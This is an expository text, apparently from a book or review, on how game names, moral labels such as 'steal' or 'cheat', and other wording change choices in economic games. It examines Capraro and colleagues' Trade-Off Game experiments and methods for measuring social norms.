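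Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs of people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, which they called the "Community Game" for some pairs and the "Wall Street Game" for others. According to a survey of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), 48 participants played seven rounds with the same partner, and cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name. The difference was there from the first round, before anyone could respond to what their partner had done.

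The name may have made people want to cooperate, perhaps because letting down a neighbour seems worse than beating a rival trader. Or it may have made them more confident that their partner would cooperate. That alone could change the choice of someone who cares only about payoffs, as in the earlier example of Ann and Ben.

Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these explanations with a one-shot game called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The survey lists 448 participants and a difference of 18.5 percentage points in favour of the Community name. But the difference vanished when one player saw the other's move before choosing. It also vanished when only one player controlled her own action, so the name could not influence what the other would do. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names change people's beliefs and not their preferences.

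On their account, a name helps people coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben both dislike unequal payoffs as much as Ann did in that example (α and β of 0.6), and both know it. When they choose at the same time, each wants to do whatever the other does, so they could both cooperate or both defect, and a friendly name may lead them to cooperate. When Ben moves second, he copies Ann. Ann can foresee this, so she is choosing between $6 each and $3 each, and she cooperates whatever the game is called. If the Community name had made people want to cooperate, more second movers should have cooperated in return when the first mover cooperated under that name.

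One objection is that moving second may change which norm people have in mind. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* examined a related procedure, in which players say in advance how they would answer each possible move. Compared with simultaneous choice, this shifted the salient norm from "give half" to "match others' behaviour", and people who expected little cooperation became more selfish. If watching the other player move has the same effect, people might follow a rule of matching instead of responding morally to the name. The objection doesn't apply to the version in which only one player controlled her action, unless that also brought a different norm to mind.

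*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the opposite effect in a repeated game where players took turns. They contributed more under the Wall Street name than under the Community name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for what players expected of each other. This reversal is hard to explain if the word "community" reliably evokes a sense of duty, whereas a name could raise or lower expectations. However, people who intend to cooperate often assume that others will too. If a name changed people's intentions, and this changed their expectations, controlling for expectations would hide the effect on intentions.

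The effects of names also vary a good deal across the eleven experiments in the survey. Some found clear effects, some found none, and a few found small differences in the opposite direction. None of the experiments that compared a label with neutral wording found a significant difference. In one of them, by Engel and Rand, people who read neutral instructions behaved much like those who read cooperative ones, and only competitive wording reduced cooperation. An unfriendly name may therefore reduce cooperation more than a friendly one increases it.

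*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment, with 188 participants in Zurich. They played in groups of four, and each had 20 points to keep or contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally, so a contributor got back 0.4 points for each point contributed. The game's name made no clear difference in a single round, but over ten rounds people contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name. Beliefs about others predicted contributions, and so did a separate measure of how much each person cared about other people's money. That measure was most closely related to contributions under the Community name. So a name may affect how far people act on the preferences they already have, which is different from changing their beliefs or preferences.

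### "I cooperate" and "I cheat"

Labels can also describe the options. In an early study, people cooperated less when the options were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were called by letters, perhaps because the words made it easier to see that defecting paid more. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) used stronger words in *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*. Some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and others between "A" and "B".

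Each participant played 20 rounds, each time with a new partner. If both players cooperated, each earned 10 cents. If both defected, neither earned anything. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the other player lost 10. After each round, participants could spend up to 9 cents on punishment, and every cent they spent cost the partner 10. A computer made the partners' choices, half of which were cooperative, but participants learned this only afterwards.

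In the first experiment, with 98 participants, the labels had no detectable effect on cooperation. In the second, with 93 participants, the partners could also punish, and did so whenever a participant defected against a cooperator. Here the moral labels clearly increased cooperation. Mieth and colleagues suggest that a norm of cooperation has more influence when people expect others to enforce it.

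A simpler explanation is that punishment made cooperation more profitable than cheating. Partners took between 10 and 90 cents from a participant who cheated them, or 50 cents on average if all amounts were equally likely. A participant who cheated a cooperator then lost 30 cents on average, instead of gaining the 10 cents she would have earned by cooperating. With half of the partners cooperating, cooperation earned nothing on average, while cheating lost 15 cents a round. A selfish participant should cooperate if she thinks more than one partner in five will. The labels could therefore have worked by making her expect more cooperation, or by making the reason for the punishment clearer.

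The results on punishment are harder to explain with payoffs or expectations. In both experiments, participants who had cooperated were more likely to punish a partner for "cheating" than for choosing "B". By then they knew what the partner had done and what everyone had earned, and they would not meet that partner again. Participants who had themselves cheated also punished cheating partners more often under the moral labels. Mutual cheating earned both players nothing, so it created no new gap in earnings for them to close. The labels didn't increase punishment of partners who had cooperated.

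The word "cheat" changed how people responded to identical payoffs. It may have made defection seem more wrong. It may also have changed what participants thought of their partner, since a person is much less likely to press a button marked "I cheat" than one marked "B" because they misunderstood the game.

### The Dictator Game with mild words

A player in the role of dictator doesn't have to predict anyone else's move, so Dreber and colleagues (2013) used the Dictator Game to test whether wording affects preferences alone. They varied the name of the game in three large experiments, and in one of them they also varied the labels of the actions. None of these changes significantly affected giving.

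*Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) compared the two games using participants from the same pool in Cologne. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players started with 100 units of money each. In the "give" version, a player could transfer any part of her money to the other player, and the experimenters doubled what she transferred. In the "take" version, she could transfer any part of the other player's money to herself, and the experimenters doubled what she left. Giving 40 and leaving 40 lead to the same payoffs. The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take" and differed only in the direction of the transfer.

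Cooperation among the 106 players was more than twice as high in the give version. Players also expected more cooperation in that version, and those who expected more cooperated more. In a matching Dictator Game, in which one person controlled 200 units, the 96 dictators were about equally generous in both versions. Goerg and colleagues think this pattern supports the view that a game's description affects choices by changing what players expect others to do. They add that their data can't prove it, because players may have based their guesses about others on their own choices.

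Other experiments with giving and taking have had mixed results. Krupka and Weber found more generosity in a version with taking, while several later studies did not. Grossman and Eckel found no difference in donations to charity, but Keser and Späth (2021), in *Charitable Giving*, found that people donated more when the instructions described the charity as the owner of the money and the donor as taking from it. According to Goerg and colleagues, the description in another experiment changed what people thought the norm of fair sharing was, but not how much they gave. That result is a problem for explanations based on norms, which would lead us to expect a change in giving too.

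### The Dictator Game with strong words

Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, used much stronger language. American online workers chose whether they or another participant would get the whole 50 cents. The versions of the instructions differed in a single verb. In one version, participants could "steal from the other participant" and get the 50 cents, or "don't steal" and get nothing. Excluding people who misunderstood the payoffs left 567 participants, or about 95 for each verb.

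| Option that keeps the 50 cents | Option that gives it up | Share who gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | Don't steal | 29.5% |
| Take | Don't take | about 15% |
| Demand | Don't demand | about 15% |
| Don't donate | Donate | about 12% |
| Don't give | Give | about 9% |
| Don't boost | Boost | 5.0% |

The approximate figures are calculated from Capraro and Vanzo's regression coefficients. People were significantly more generous in the "steal" version than in any other. They were significantly less generous in the "boost" version than in the "demand" and "take" versions, and the other differences between pairs of verbs were not clearly distinguishable from chance. Giving the selfish option a bad name seems to have increased generosity more than giving the generous option a good one.

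To find out whether moral judgements could explain this, Capraro and Vanzo asked 221 other people to rate both options in every version on a five-point scale from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". For each verb, they subtracted the average rating of the selfish option from that of the generous one. The differences varied across the six verbs in much the same way as the choices did. We would expect this if people give up 50 cents when the moral advantage of doing so outweighs the loss. But the comparison uses six averages, and the people who rated the options were not the people who chose between them.

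The wording may also have affected whose money dictators thought it was. "Steal" implies that the 50 cents belonged to the other participant, which would give a dictator who cares about property a reason to leave it alone. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because "take from the other participant" also suggests that the money was the other person's, and only about half as many people gave it up in that version.

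Participants might also have guessed that an experimenter who writes "steal" disapproves of it. People seem to understand that such words can influence a dictator's choice. In *Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2022), 332 recipients chose which of the six descriptions a dictator would read, and they picked the "steal" version more often than the one time in six expected by chance. In a second experiment, with only "steal" and "boost" to choose from, half of those who chose "steal" expected the dictator to give up the money, compared with a quarter of those who chose "boost". Dictators did give up the money more often after reading "steal", but less often than each group expected. In a third experiment, recipients chose "steal" more often than dictators did, so a general liking for the word doesn't explain their choice.

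Political language can push different people in different directions. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, described a series of dictator games either neutrally or in the language of taxation. The tax language made Democrats prefer more equal outcomes and Republicans reluctant to redistribute, and it changed the norms each group perceived as well as their choices. This is hard to explain as a demand effect unless Democrats and Republicans drew different conclusions about what the experimenter wanted. It also fits poorly with Krupka and Weber's original formula, in which everyone in a society shares the same norm. Averages can hide such effects, since a description that made half the participants more generous and the other half less so could appear to have no effect.

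### Why the results differ

The strength of the words explains at least part of the conflict. Capraro and Vanzo kept the options and the sum of money the same across their versions. Results for "take" and "give" did not differ significantly, in line with the null results of Goerg and colleagues, but results for "steal" differed substantially from both. Goerg and colleagues point out that their neutral descriptions were much more subtle than Capraro and Vanzo's verbs.

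The lack of a significant difference between "take" and "give" is not strong evidence that they have the same effect. If the true rates of generosity were 15 and 9 per cent, researchers would need roughly 450 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Capraro and Vanzo had about 95 in each group. Goerg and colleagues had 48 dictators in each group, and their estimate of the effect (−3.6, standard error 9.2) is consistent with a moderate difference in either direction. Small samples are a less convincing explanation for the results of Dreber and colleagues, because their experiments were large.

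The number of options may matter too. In an ordinary Dictator Game, someone who feels uneasy about keeping everything can hand over a little. With only two options, she has to give up all the money or commit what the instructions call theft. Capraro and Vanzo chose this format so that they could change the description by replacing one word, which would be hard if a dictator could leave 20 cents and "steal" 30. None of these studies varied the number of options and the strength of the words independently, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

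### Rejecting an offer or reducing a payoff

In an Ultimatum Game, Eriksson and colleagues (2017) called turning down an offer "rejecting the proposer's offer" for some responders and "reducing the proposer's payoff" for others. Capraro and colleagues report that responders were more likely to turn down an offer when this was called rejecting it, and that a change in what people thought was morally right seemed to explain the difference.

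Both labels are accurate, but "rejecting the offer" draws attention to a deal that the responder may find unfair, and "reducing the payoff" to the harm she does by refusing it. Suppose Carla is offered $2 out of $10, and that her μ, the weight she puts on doing right, is 8. Refusing costs her $2, so in Capraro and Perc's model she refuses if she rates the rightness of refusing at least 2/8, or 0.25, above that of accepting. If she rates accepting at 0.4, "rejecting the offer" at 0.7 and "reducing the payoff" at 0.5, she refuses under the first label and accepts under the second.

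This result is better evidence against purely outcome-based preferences than the effects of names in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the responder already knows the offer. Together with the "steal" version of the Dictator Game, it shows that Ellingsen and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend to all wording. Names such as "Community Game" may change choices mainly by changing beliefs about what the other player will do, but words that imply an action is right or wrong can change choices even when there is no move to predict. Labels have similar effects in the Trade-Off Game, where one person decides for everyone, as in the Dictator Game.

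### Preferences over descriptions

People may respond to wording because they have preferences about the words themselves. Capraro and colleagues propose that utility can depend on the language in which people describe the world. In such a model, "I steal 50 cents" and "I take 50 cents" can have different utilities even though the payoffs are identical. The researchers treat moral preferences as a special case, in which the utility of a sentence reflects the moral value of the action it describes.

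Many effects of language have nothing to do with morality. Capraro and colleagues mention that even experienced physicians evaluate a treatment differently when they read its survival rate instead of its mortality rate. The credit card lobby wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. People can dislike a surcharge without thinking it is wrong. Similarly, people in an economic game might recoil from an ugly word without making a moral judgement.

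A description can also tell people what kind of situation they are in. Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017), in *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, described an Ultimatum Game over $1 as a currency exchange between a banker and a customer. In a pilot study with 374 people, proposers offered 43.5 per cent of the money on average in the ordinary game. They offered 18 per cent when they were customers and the offer was the bank's fee, and 69 per cent when they were bankers and the offer was what remained after the fee. These shifts are far larger than most moral labels have produced. The words "bank fee" suggest a standard of fairness without praising or condemning anyone. Participants said that a fair fee for changing money in real life would be about 8 per cent. Proposers' beliefs about what the other player would accept could also have played a part.

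The language-based theory can accommodate every result that the moral theory can, because it includes the moral theory. That generality is also a weakness, since a theory that lets any sentence have any utility rules out very little. To compare the two, suppose that the utility of an action a under a description d is

u(a, d) = v(π(a)) + μ · P(a, d) + L(a, d)

The first two terms come from Capraro and Perc's model, except that the rating P now depends on the description. The term L(a, d) is how appealing or unpleasant the description is for other reasons. If only moral judgements matter, L is zero. If people respond to the words but don't care about doing right, μ is zero.

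One test compares two descriptions that people rate as equally right but that differ in some other way, such as presenting the money as a gain or as a loss avoided. If choices still differ, L isn't zero. The reverse test changes people's judgements while keeping the description of the options the same. If Carla keeps the money only after her friend's argument about windfalls, the words on the screen can't be the reason. A defender of language-based preferences could reply that Carla now describes the choice to herself differently, so the theory is testable only if its defenders say in advance which descriptions count.

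Both tests depend on a measure of moral judgement that doesn't simply record what a word means. Capraro and Vanzo asked people how they would judge the choice "to steal". People could call stealing wrong because of what the word means, without believing that a dictator who keeps 50 cents has done anything wrong. The raters read all six versions and could have noticed that the payoffs never changed, yet they still rated the options differently. Experimenters could have each person read only one version and then ask, in neutral terms, how wrong it is to end up with the 50 cents and leave the other person nothing. If those who had read "steal" judged this more harshly than those who had read "take", the word would have changed their view of the action itself.

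## The Trade-Off Game: equality against efficiency

In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) found that 88.8 per cent of the people they asked thought giving half was the morally right thing to do in the Dictator Game. An equal split could therefore reflect either a preference for doing what is right or a preference for certain payoffs. The right choice is less clear in the Trade-Off Game, where one person chooses between equality and a larger total for three people. Capraro and Rand described one option or the other as the nice thing to do, and looked at who chose the option they had labelled this way.

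### One choice under two descriptions

Player A chose between 13 cents for each player and an efficient but unequal division of 15 cents for herself, 23 for Player B and 13 for Player C. B and C had no say. In the "give" version, everyone started with 13 cents. A could leave things as they were or "be nice", which earned her another 2 cents and B another 10. In the "equalise" version, the players started with 15, 23 and 13 cents, and being nice meant giving up 2 cents "to restore equality", which also cost B 10 cents.

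The two possible results were the same in both versions. With three players, Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages the gaps between A and the other two. Equal payoffs have a utility of 13. Under the efficient division, A is 8 cents behind B and 2 cents ahead of C, so her utility is

15 − α · 8/2 − β · 2/2 = 15 − 4α − β

She therefore chooses equality if 4α + β is more than 2, however the options are labelled. If α and β are both 0.6, the efficient option has a utility of 12 and she chooses equality. If both are 0.3, the efficient option has a utility of 13.5 and she chooses it. A selfish person also chooses efficiency, for the extra 2 cents. So does someone with social-welfare preferences, because two players gain and nobody loses.

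In the first experiment, with 498 American online workers, 47.2 per cent chose equality when it was the nice option, and 5.6 per cent chose it when efficiency was the nice option. No utility function defined only on payoffs can explain this difference. Beliefs about other players can't explain it either, since nobody else makes a move. Almost half of the participants in the equalise version paid 2 cents to reduce B's earnings by 10 cents, though no one became richer. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's measure of appropriateness also fails to explain the difference. Total dissatisfaction is 12 cents for equality and zero for efficiency in both versions, so efficiency should always be the more appropriate option.

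### The reversed correlation

The label may affect choices only because people are unsure what to do in this game. To test whether the same motive explains generosity in ordinary games, Capraro and Rand also had each participant play a Prisoner's Dilemma without moral labels. If cooperators care about equality, they should choose equality in the Trade-Off Game more often than defectors do, and if they care about the total payoff, they should choose efficiency more often. In both cases, the label shouldn't change which option cooperators choose more often than defectors. But if cooperators want to do what is right, they should tend to choose whichever option is called nice.

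The correlation between people's choices in the Trade-Off Game and their cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reversed depending on which option was the nice one. When equality was the nice option, 49.1 per cent of those who chose it cooperated, compared with 22.7 per cent of those who chose efficiency. When efficiency was the nice option, 36.3 per cent of those who chose it cooperated, compared with about 14 per cent of those who chose equality.

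However, only about 14 people chose equality when efficiency was the nice option, and two of them cooperated. If five had cooperated, their rate would have been about the same as among those who chose efficiency. This half of the reversal was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). The correlation changed significantly between the two versions (p = 0.003), mostly because of the large difference in the equalise version.

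In the second experiment, 379 people divided 10 cents in a Dictator Game instead, so expectations about the other player didn't matter. The third experiment, with 263 people, replaced "nice" with other words. Equality was the "more fair" option in one version, and efficiency was the "more generous" option in the other.

In all these experiments, being nice or generous in the second game meant doing something, so the correlation might have come from a preference for acting over doing nothing. The sixth experiment, with 275 people, therefore used a Dictator Game in which both players started with 5 cents and the dictator's generous choice was to do nothing rather than take money from the other player.

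| Experiment | Chose equality when the label favoured it | Chose equality when the label favoured efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 47.2% | 5.6% |
| Second (Dictator Game) | 49.2% | 9.3% |
| Third (Dictator Game, "fair" or "generous") | 55.3% | 22.9% |
| Sixth (Dictator Game with taking) | 48.2% | 13.9% |

The next table shows how often each group cooperated, or how much of the money they gave or left to the other person.

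| Experiment | Label favoured equality: chose equality | Label favoured equality: chose efficiency | Label favoured efficiency: chose equality | Label favoured efficiency: chose efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 23% | 14% | 36% |
| Second | 40% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| Third | 37% | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Sixth | 40% | 14% | 9% | 27% |

The reversal appeared every time. Both halves of it were statistically significant in the three experiments with a Dictator Game, although the group that chose equality against the label never had more than about 30 people.

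Inequality aversion predicts choices in the Trade-Off Game especially badly. A dictator with Fehr-Schmidt preferences who gives half has a β of at least 0.5 and an α at least as large, so 4α + β is at least 2.5 and she should choose equality in the Trade-Off Game. In the give version of the second experiment, participants gave an average of about 29 per cent of their money. If everyone gave half or nothing, as the basic formula predicts, about 58 per cent must have given half and should therefore have chosen equality, but only 9.3 per cent of participants chose it.

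### Judgements of right and other people's choices

Capraro and Rand meant the labels to change what people thought was right. To check whether they did, a fourth experiment described the games to 369 other people and asked them which option was morally right. In the equalise version, 76.8 per cent said the equal option, and in the give version, 86.4 per cent said the efficient one.

These answers partly reflect the wording, because participants were choosing between "be nice" and "don't be nice", and few people would call it right not to be nice. More surprisingly, almost a quarter rejected the label in the equalise version. They presumably decided from the payoffs that taking 10 cents from B wasn't right, whatever it was called.

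A label might also suggest what most people do. In the fifth experiment, 496 participants saw the choices of five earlier players before making their own. The label shifted the share choosing equality from 11.7 to 65.9 per cent when four of the five had chosen equality, and from 16.2 to 53.6 per cent when four had chosen efficiency. This information slightly changed the strength of the label's effect but did not detectably change the correlation with giving.

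Capraro and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people follow their personal norm when it conflicts with the descriptive norm, though they add that little is known about such conflicts. The comparison also depends on how strong the two hints were. An explicit instruction about what is nice is hard to miss, while the choices of five strangers are weak evidence of what people generally do. It is also unclear whether the label changed a personal norm. Capraro and Rand called the manipulated norm "injunctive", whereas Capraro and Perc later attributed the same results to personal norms. In the fourth experiment, the experimenters asked participants for their own views, which fits the later description better, but didn't ask what they thought others would approve of.

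### Removing self-interest and action

*Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* (Tappin and Capraro, 2018) identifies two flaws in this design. One is that efficiency paid the chooser 2 cents more, so selfish people would choose it in the Trade-Off Game and also give nothing in the Dictator Game. That alone could make those who chose equality in the equalise version look generous, even if nobody cared about doing right. In the give version, the selfish people would be grouped with those who chose efficiency because it was nice, making that group look less generous.

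The other flaw is that the nice option always changed the starting division, while the alternative kept it. People often judge actions and omissions differently, and some do so more than others. Capraro and Rand's sixth experiment had people take instead of give in the Dictator Game, but this didn't remove the problem from the Trade-Off Game.

Tappin and Capraro corrected both flaws in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods of analysis in advance. The efficient division now paid 13, 23 and 13 cents, so the chooser earned the same either way, and there was no starting division to change. Participants played the Dictator Game first, then one of four versions of the Trade-Off Game, each with a moral label on just one option. The efficient option was called "generous" or "unfair", or the equal one was called "fair" or "ungenerous". The analysis included 784 of the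 801 people who completed the experiment.

When the label favoured efficiency, 69.2 per cent of participants chose the efficient option, compared with 39.9 per cent when the label favoured equality. Praising one option worked about as well as criticising the other. In the Dictator Game with loaded verbs, by contrast, "steal" had the largest effect. But "unfair" is milder than "steal", and "fair" and "unfair" are closer to being opposites than "boost" and "steal" are.

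The reversed correlation also held, though the differences were modest, and both were statistically significant. When the label favoured equality, participants who chose equality had given 3.40 cents out of 10 in the Dictator Game, compared with 2.38 for those who chose efficiency. When the label favoured efficiency, those who chose efficiency had given 3.19 cents, compared with 2.53 for those who chose equality.

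These averages understate how generous the people who followed the label were, because many who chose the favoured option would have chosen it anyway. Suppose nobody avoids an option because the label favours it. Then the 30.8 per cent who chose equality against the label would have chosen it under either label, and so would the 39.9 per cent who chose efficiency against the label. The remaining 29.3 per cent choose whatever the label favours. When the label favoured equality, 60.1 per cent chose it and gave 3.40 cents on average. This group consisted of the people who always choose equality, who gave 2.53 cents, and the people who follow the label, whose average gift must have been

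(0.601 × 3.40 − 0.308 × 2.53) / 0.293 = 4.3 cents

Making the same calculation with the people who chose efficiency when the label favoured it also gives 4.3 cents.

| What people choose | Share of participants | Average gift out of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality under either label | 31% | 2.5 |
| Efficiency under either label | 40% | 2.4 |
| Whatever the label favours | 29% | 4.3 |

So the people whose choices depended on the label had given nearly half of their money before they saw any label. In Capraro and Rand's second experiment, the same method indicates that this group gave about 45 per cent of their money and the others gave less than 20 per cent.

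This also helps with a problem that the corrected game creates, which is that a purely selfish chooser no longer has a reason to prefer either option and might choose by the label. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the efficient division now has a utility of 13 − 5α, so anyone who minds being behind at all chooses equality, and only someone with an α of zero is indifferent. If the label's effect had come from these indifferent, selfish people, those who followed the label should have been the least generous dictators, but they were the most generous.

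### Replications and other hints

Later experiments have repeatedly found that moral labels change choices in the Trade-Off Game, but Capraro was an author of most of them. A team in China tested moral labels independently in *Choosing an equitable or efficient option* (2019), varying the stakes and how the money was divided. The labels had a significant effect when the stakes were low but not when they were high. They also had no significant effect when the chooser's own payoff stayed the same or changed little while the other players' payoffs changed a lot. This second result seems to conflict with Tappin and Capraro's experiment, where the chooser's payoff stayed the same and the label had a clear effect.

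Huang, Lei and colleagues (2020) then tried a less direct hint in *Maxims nudge equitable or efficient choices in a Trade-Off Game*. They put sayings about justice on the walls, desks and computer screens of one room, and sayings in praise of efficiency on those of another. The 455 participants, students at a medical college in Wuhu, chose between 150 units of money for each player and a division of 120, 150 and 230 units. The chooser's share of the unequal division varied between groups.

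When the chooser got 150 units either way, 58.5 per cent chose equality in the room with sayings about justice and 35.9 per cent in the other room. In a second experiment with 567 students, the shares were 61.8 and 35.1 per cent, and raising the stakes a hundredfold made no difference. But the sayings had no significant effect when choosing the efficient option changed the chooser's own payoff. So a hint may sway people when both options pay them the same. It may be too weak to outweigh their own money, although Capraro and Rand's labels did outweigh 2 cents.

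The Chinese experiments are harder to interpret because between 40 and 50 per cent of the students chose equality whether efficiency would have raised their own payoff to 230 units or cut it to 120. Huang and colleagues suggest that students from a collectivist culture may be reluctant to look selfish. The students may also have been inattentive, since a person who cares at all about her own money should find equality more attractive when efficiency lowers her payoff. The experiments didn't include a second game, so they couldn't test whether the reversed correlation would also replicate.

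Participants might follow moral labels to look good. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (Capraro, Jordan and Tappin, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 9,601 people. In the first three, participants played a Trade-Off Game, with or without a moral label, and then a trust game, in which another player decided how much money to entrust to them. Some participants knew that this player would first see their choice in the Trade-Off Game. They had a reason to look moral, because a player who trusted them would send more money.

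Being observed didn't significantly strengthen the effect of the label. In the first two experiments, which had 3,610 participants and were reported in an earlier version of the paper (Capraro, Jordan and Tappin, 2020), the label's effect was 74 per cent as large in private as in public, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, the same kind of observation did strengthen people's response to information about what others considered moral. Participants therefore seem to have cared about being observed, but it doesn't seem to have changed how they responded to the label. As the researchers acknowledge, people may still behave out of habit as if someone were watching. The experimenters also recorded the "private" choices, so this comparison can't rule out that participants wanted to please them.

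The first two experiments also found a weaker correlation between games. Among participants whose choices were private, those who chose the option called "fair" returned about 5 percentage points more of the money in the trust game than those who didn't. In the combined data, choosing equality predicted higher returns only when that option was called fair. But this pattern came from the second experiment and did not appear in the first.

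In *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms*, Human and Capraro (2020) compared two ways of trying to change norms, in three preregistered experiments with 1,799 people. To target the personal norm, they called the equal option "fair" and the efficient one "unfair". To target the injunctive norm, they told participants that nine out of ten earlier players considered a certain choice morally right.

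| Description of the game | Chose equality, first experiment | Chose equality, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39.4% | 33.2% |
| "Fair" and "unfair" | 61.1% | 52.2% |
| Neutral, with a message favouring equality | – | 49.4% |

The label and the message had similar effects, and combining them had no more effect than using the label alone. When the message favoured efficiency and the label favoured equality, some people seemed to follow the message and others the label. Human and Capraro suggest that some people want to do right in a general sense, and follow whatever guidance they get until it conflicts. A third experiment looked at whether personality differences explain which of the two people follow. People who care about appearing moral were slightly more likely to follow the message, but the evidence was weak. People for whom morality is central to their view of themselves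 were not clearly more likely to follow the label.

It is uncertain how well these methods separate the two norms. Hearing that nine out of ten people think equality is right could change a participant's own opinion, and reading that an option is "unfair" could change what she expects others to think of her.

### The stag hunt

The moral explanation was less successful in the stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between a safe option and a cooperative one that pays more only if the other player cooperates too. In *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, by Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, the safe option paid 25 cents. Cooperating paid 40 cents if the other player cooperated and 5 cents if not. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody can gain by defecting against a cooperator. A player who cares only about her own average earnings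 cooperates if she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is above four sevenths, or about 57 per cent.

After the stag hunt, the 436 participants played a Trade-Off Game that paid the chooser 13 cents whichever option they picked. The labels worked as before, with 82.7 per cent choosing efficiency when it was labelled "generous" and 37.5 per cent when it was labelled "unfair". But the correlation with cooperation did not reverse.

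| Choice in the Trade-Off Game | Cooperated in the stag hunt when the label favoured equality | Cooperated in the stag hunt when the label favoured efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 59.3% | 63.2% |
| Efficiency | 72.8% | 61.0% |

The researchers conclude that a preference for efficiency explains cooperation in the stag hunt better than a preference for doing right. Their evidence comes from the version whose instructions called efficiency unfair. People who chose it anyway presumably cared a lot about the total payoff, and they cooperated significantly more than those who chose equality. When the label favoured efficiency, there was no such difference. Across both versions the difference was small, with about 65 per cent of those who chose efficiency cooperating, compared with 60 per cent of those who chose equality. It is clearer that following the label did not go with cooperation,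 since about 60 per cent of those who followed it cooperated, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't.

In a separate survey, 53 of 87 people (61 per cent) said cooperating in the stag hunt was morally right, compared with 81 per cent for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Capraro and colleagues suggest that people see less moral value in cooperation when it doesn't require a sacrifice. If so, the exception limits the moral preference hypothesis but doesn't contradict it. The hypothesis is about unselfish behaviour, and in the stag hunt even a selfish person has good reason to cooperate with a partner she trusts. People's expectations about their partners may also have hidden any effect of morality, because someone who thinks cooperation is right may still not want to risk getting only 5 cents.

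### Following hints or doing right

People who follow moral labels might follow any hint about how to behave. Suppose 100 people play the Dictator Game and then the corrected Trade-Off Game. Forty of them do whatever the instructions seem to recommend. When asked in the Dictator Game how much they want to donate, they take the question as a hint to share and give 5 cents. The other 60 give nothing and choose at random in the Trade-Off Game.

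If the label favours equality, 70 people choose it (the 40 who follow hints and half of the others), and their average gift is 200/70, or about 2.9 cents. The 30 who choose efficiency have given nothing. If the label favours efficiency, the two groups' figures swap. The correlation between choice and giving therefore reverses, even though nobody in the example cares about doing right.

Capraro and Rand deliberately gave participants a hint about what was appropriate, and write that "the demand effect is our manipulation, rather than being a confound". This is a good answer if they claim only that such hints change choices in the Trade-Off Game. It doesn't show that a wish to do right also explains giving in the Dictator Game, because that game may contain hints of its own. In its instructions, they asked participants how much they would "donate", and told them twice that the other person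 was real and would really get the donation.

Some results are evidence against the crudest form of compliance, in which participants follow any hint from the experimenter. In the version with taking, the instructions asked how much the dictator wanted to take, yet participants who had followed the label took less. Participants also paid little attention to the choices of five earlier players, which were another hint. But people who follow only hints about what the experimenter considers proper would behave the same way.

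The two motives can also be hard to separate in principle. Carla may want to do what is right but be unsure whether equality or efficiency matters more. If the instructions call one option fair, she may take that as evidence that it is right and choose it for moral reasons. Someone who simply follows the instructions would make the same choice, but the two should choose differently when the hint is clearly mistaken or has nothing to do with morality. Experimenters could ask participants to choose "Option 1" without giving a reason, and see whether those who obey are also unusually generous in the dictator game. If they were as generous as the people who follow moral labels, compliance would be the simpler explanation.

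### Morality instead of payoffs, or as well

Capraro and Rand conclude that a general preference for morality drives generosity, rather than preferences for equality or efficiency as such. Their experiments rule out payoffs as the whole explanation, but the results fit better with Capraro and Perc's later view that people care about morality in addition to payoffs.

If people in the first experiment had cared only about doing right, the share choosing each option should have roughly matched the share calling it right. When efficiency was the nice option, 86.4 per cent of the raters called it right and 94.4 per cent of the players chose it. When equality was the nice option, 76.8 per cent called it right but only 47.2 per cent chose it. The raters and players were different people, but many players seem to have set aside what they thought was right, either to earn 2 more cents or to let B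 keep 10. None of Capraro and Rand's participants had to give up more than 2 cents to follow the "nice" label, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have given up a dollar.

By the calculation above, about 71 per cent of participants in the corrected game would have chosen the same option under either label. These participants contributed about 58 per cent of the money given in the Dictator Game.

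But a person who ignores the label may still care about morality. Someone who chooses equality under both labels may dislike unequal payoffs, or may believe that equality is right and the label is wrong. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters would have to ask people what they think is right and compare their answers with their choices.

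## Measuring moral judgements and comparing them with choices

To compare people's choices with their moral judgements, researchers have to measure the judgements. Simply asking is risky, because people who have no money at stake may answer carelessly or say what makes them look good. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), found a way to reward accurate answers, at least about what society approves of.

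### Paying people to guess the common rating

Krupka and Weber had 199 participants in Pittsburgh and Michigan read about an "Individual A" who could divide money with a stranger. The participants never played this game themselves. They rated each possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then picked one division at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in their session.

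Because of this payment, participants can sometimes earn more by answering insincerely. If Carla sees nothing wrong with keeping all $10 but expects the others to call it very inappropriate, she can expect to earn more by calling it very inappropriate too. Her answer therefore measures the injunctive norm, not her own opinion.

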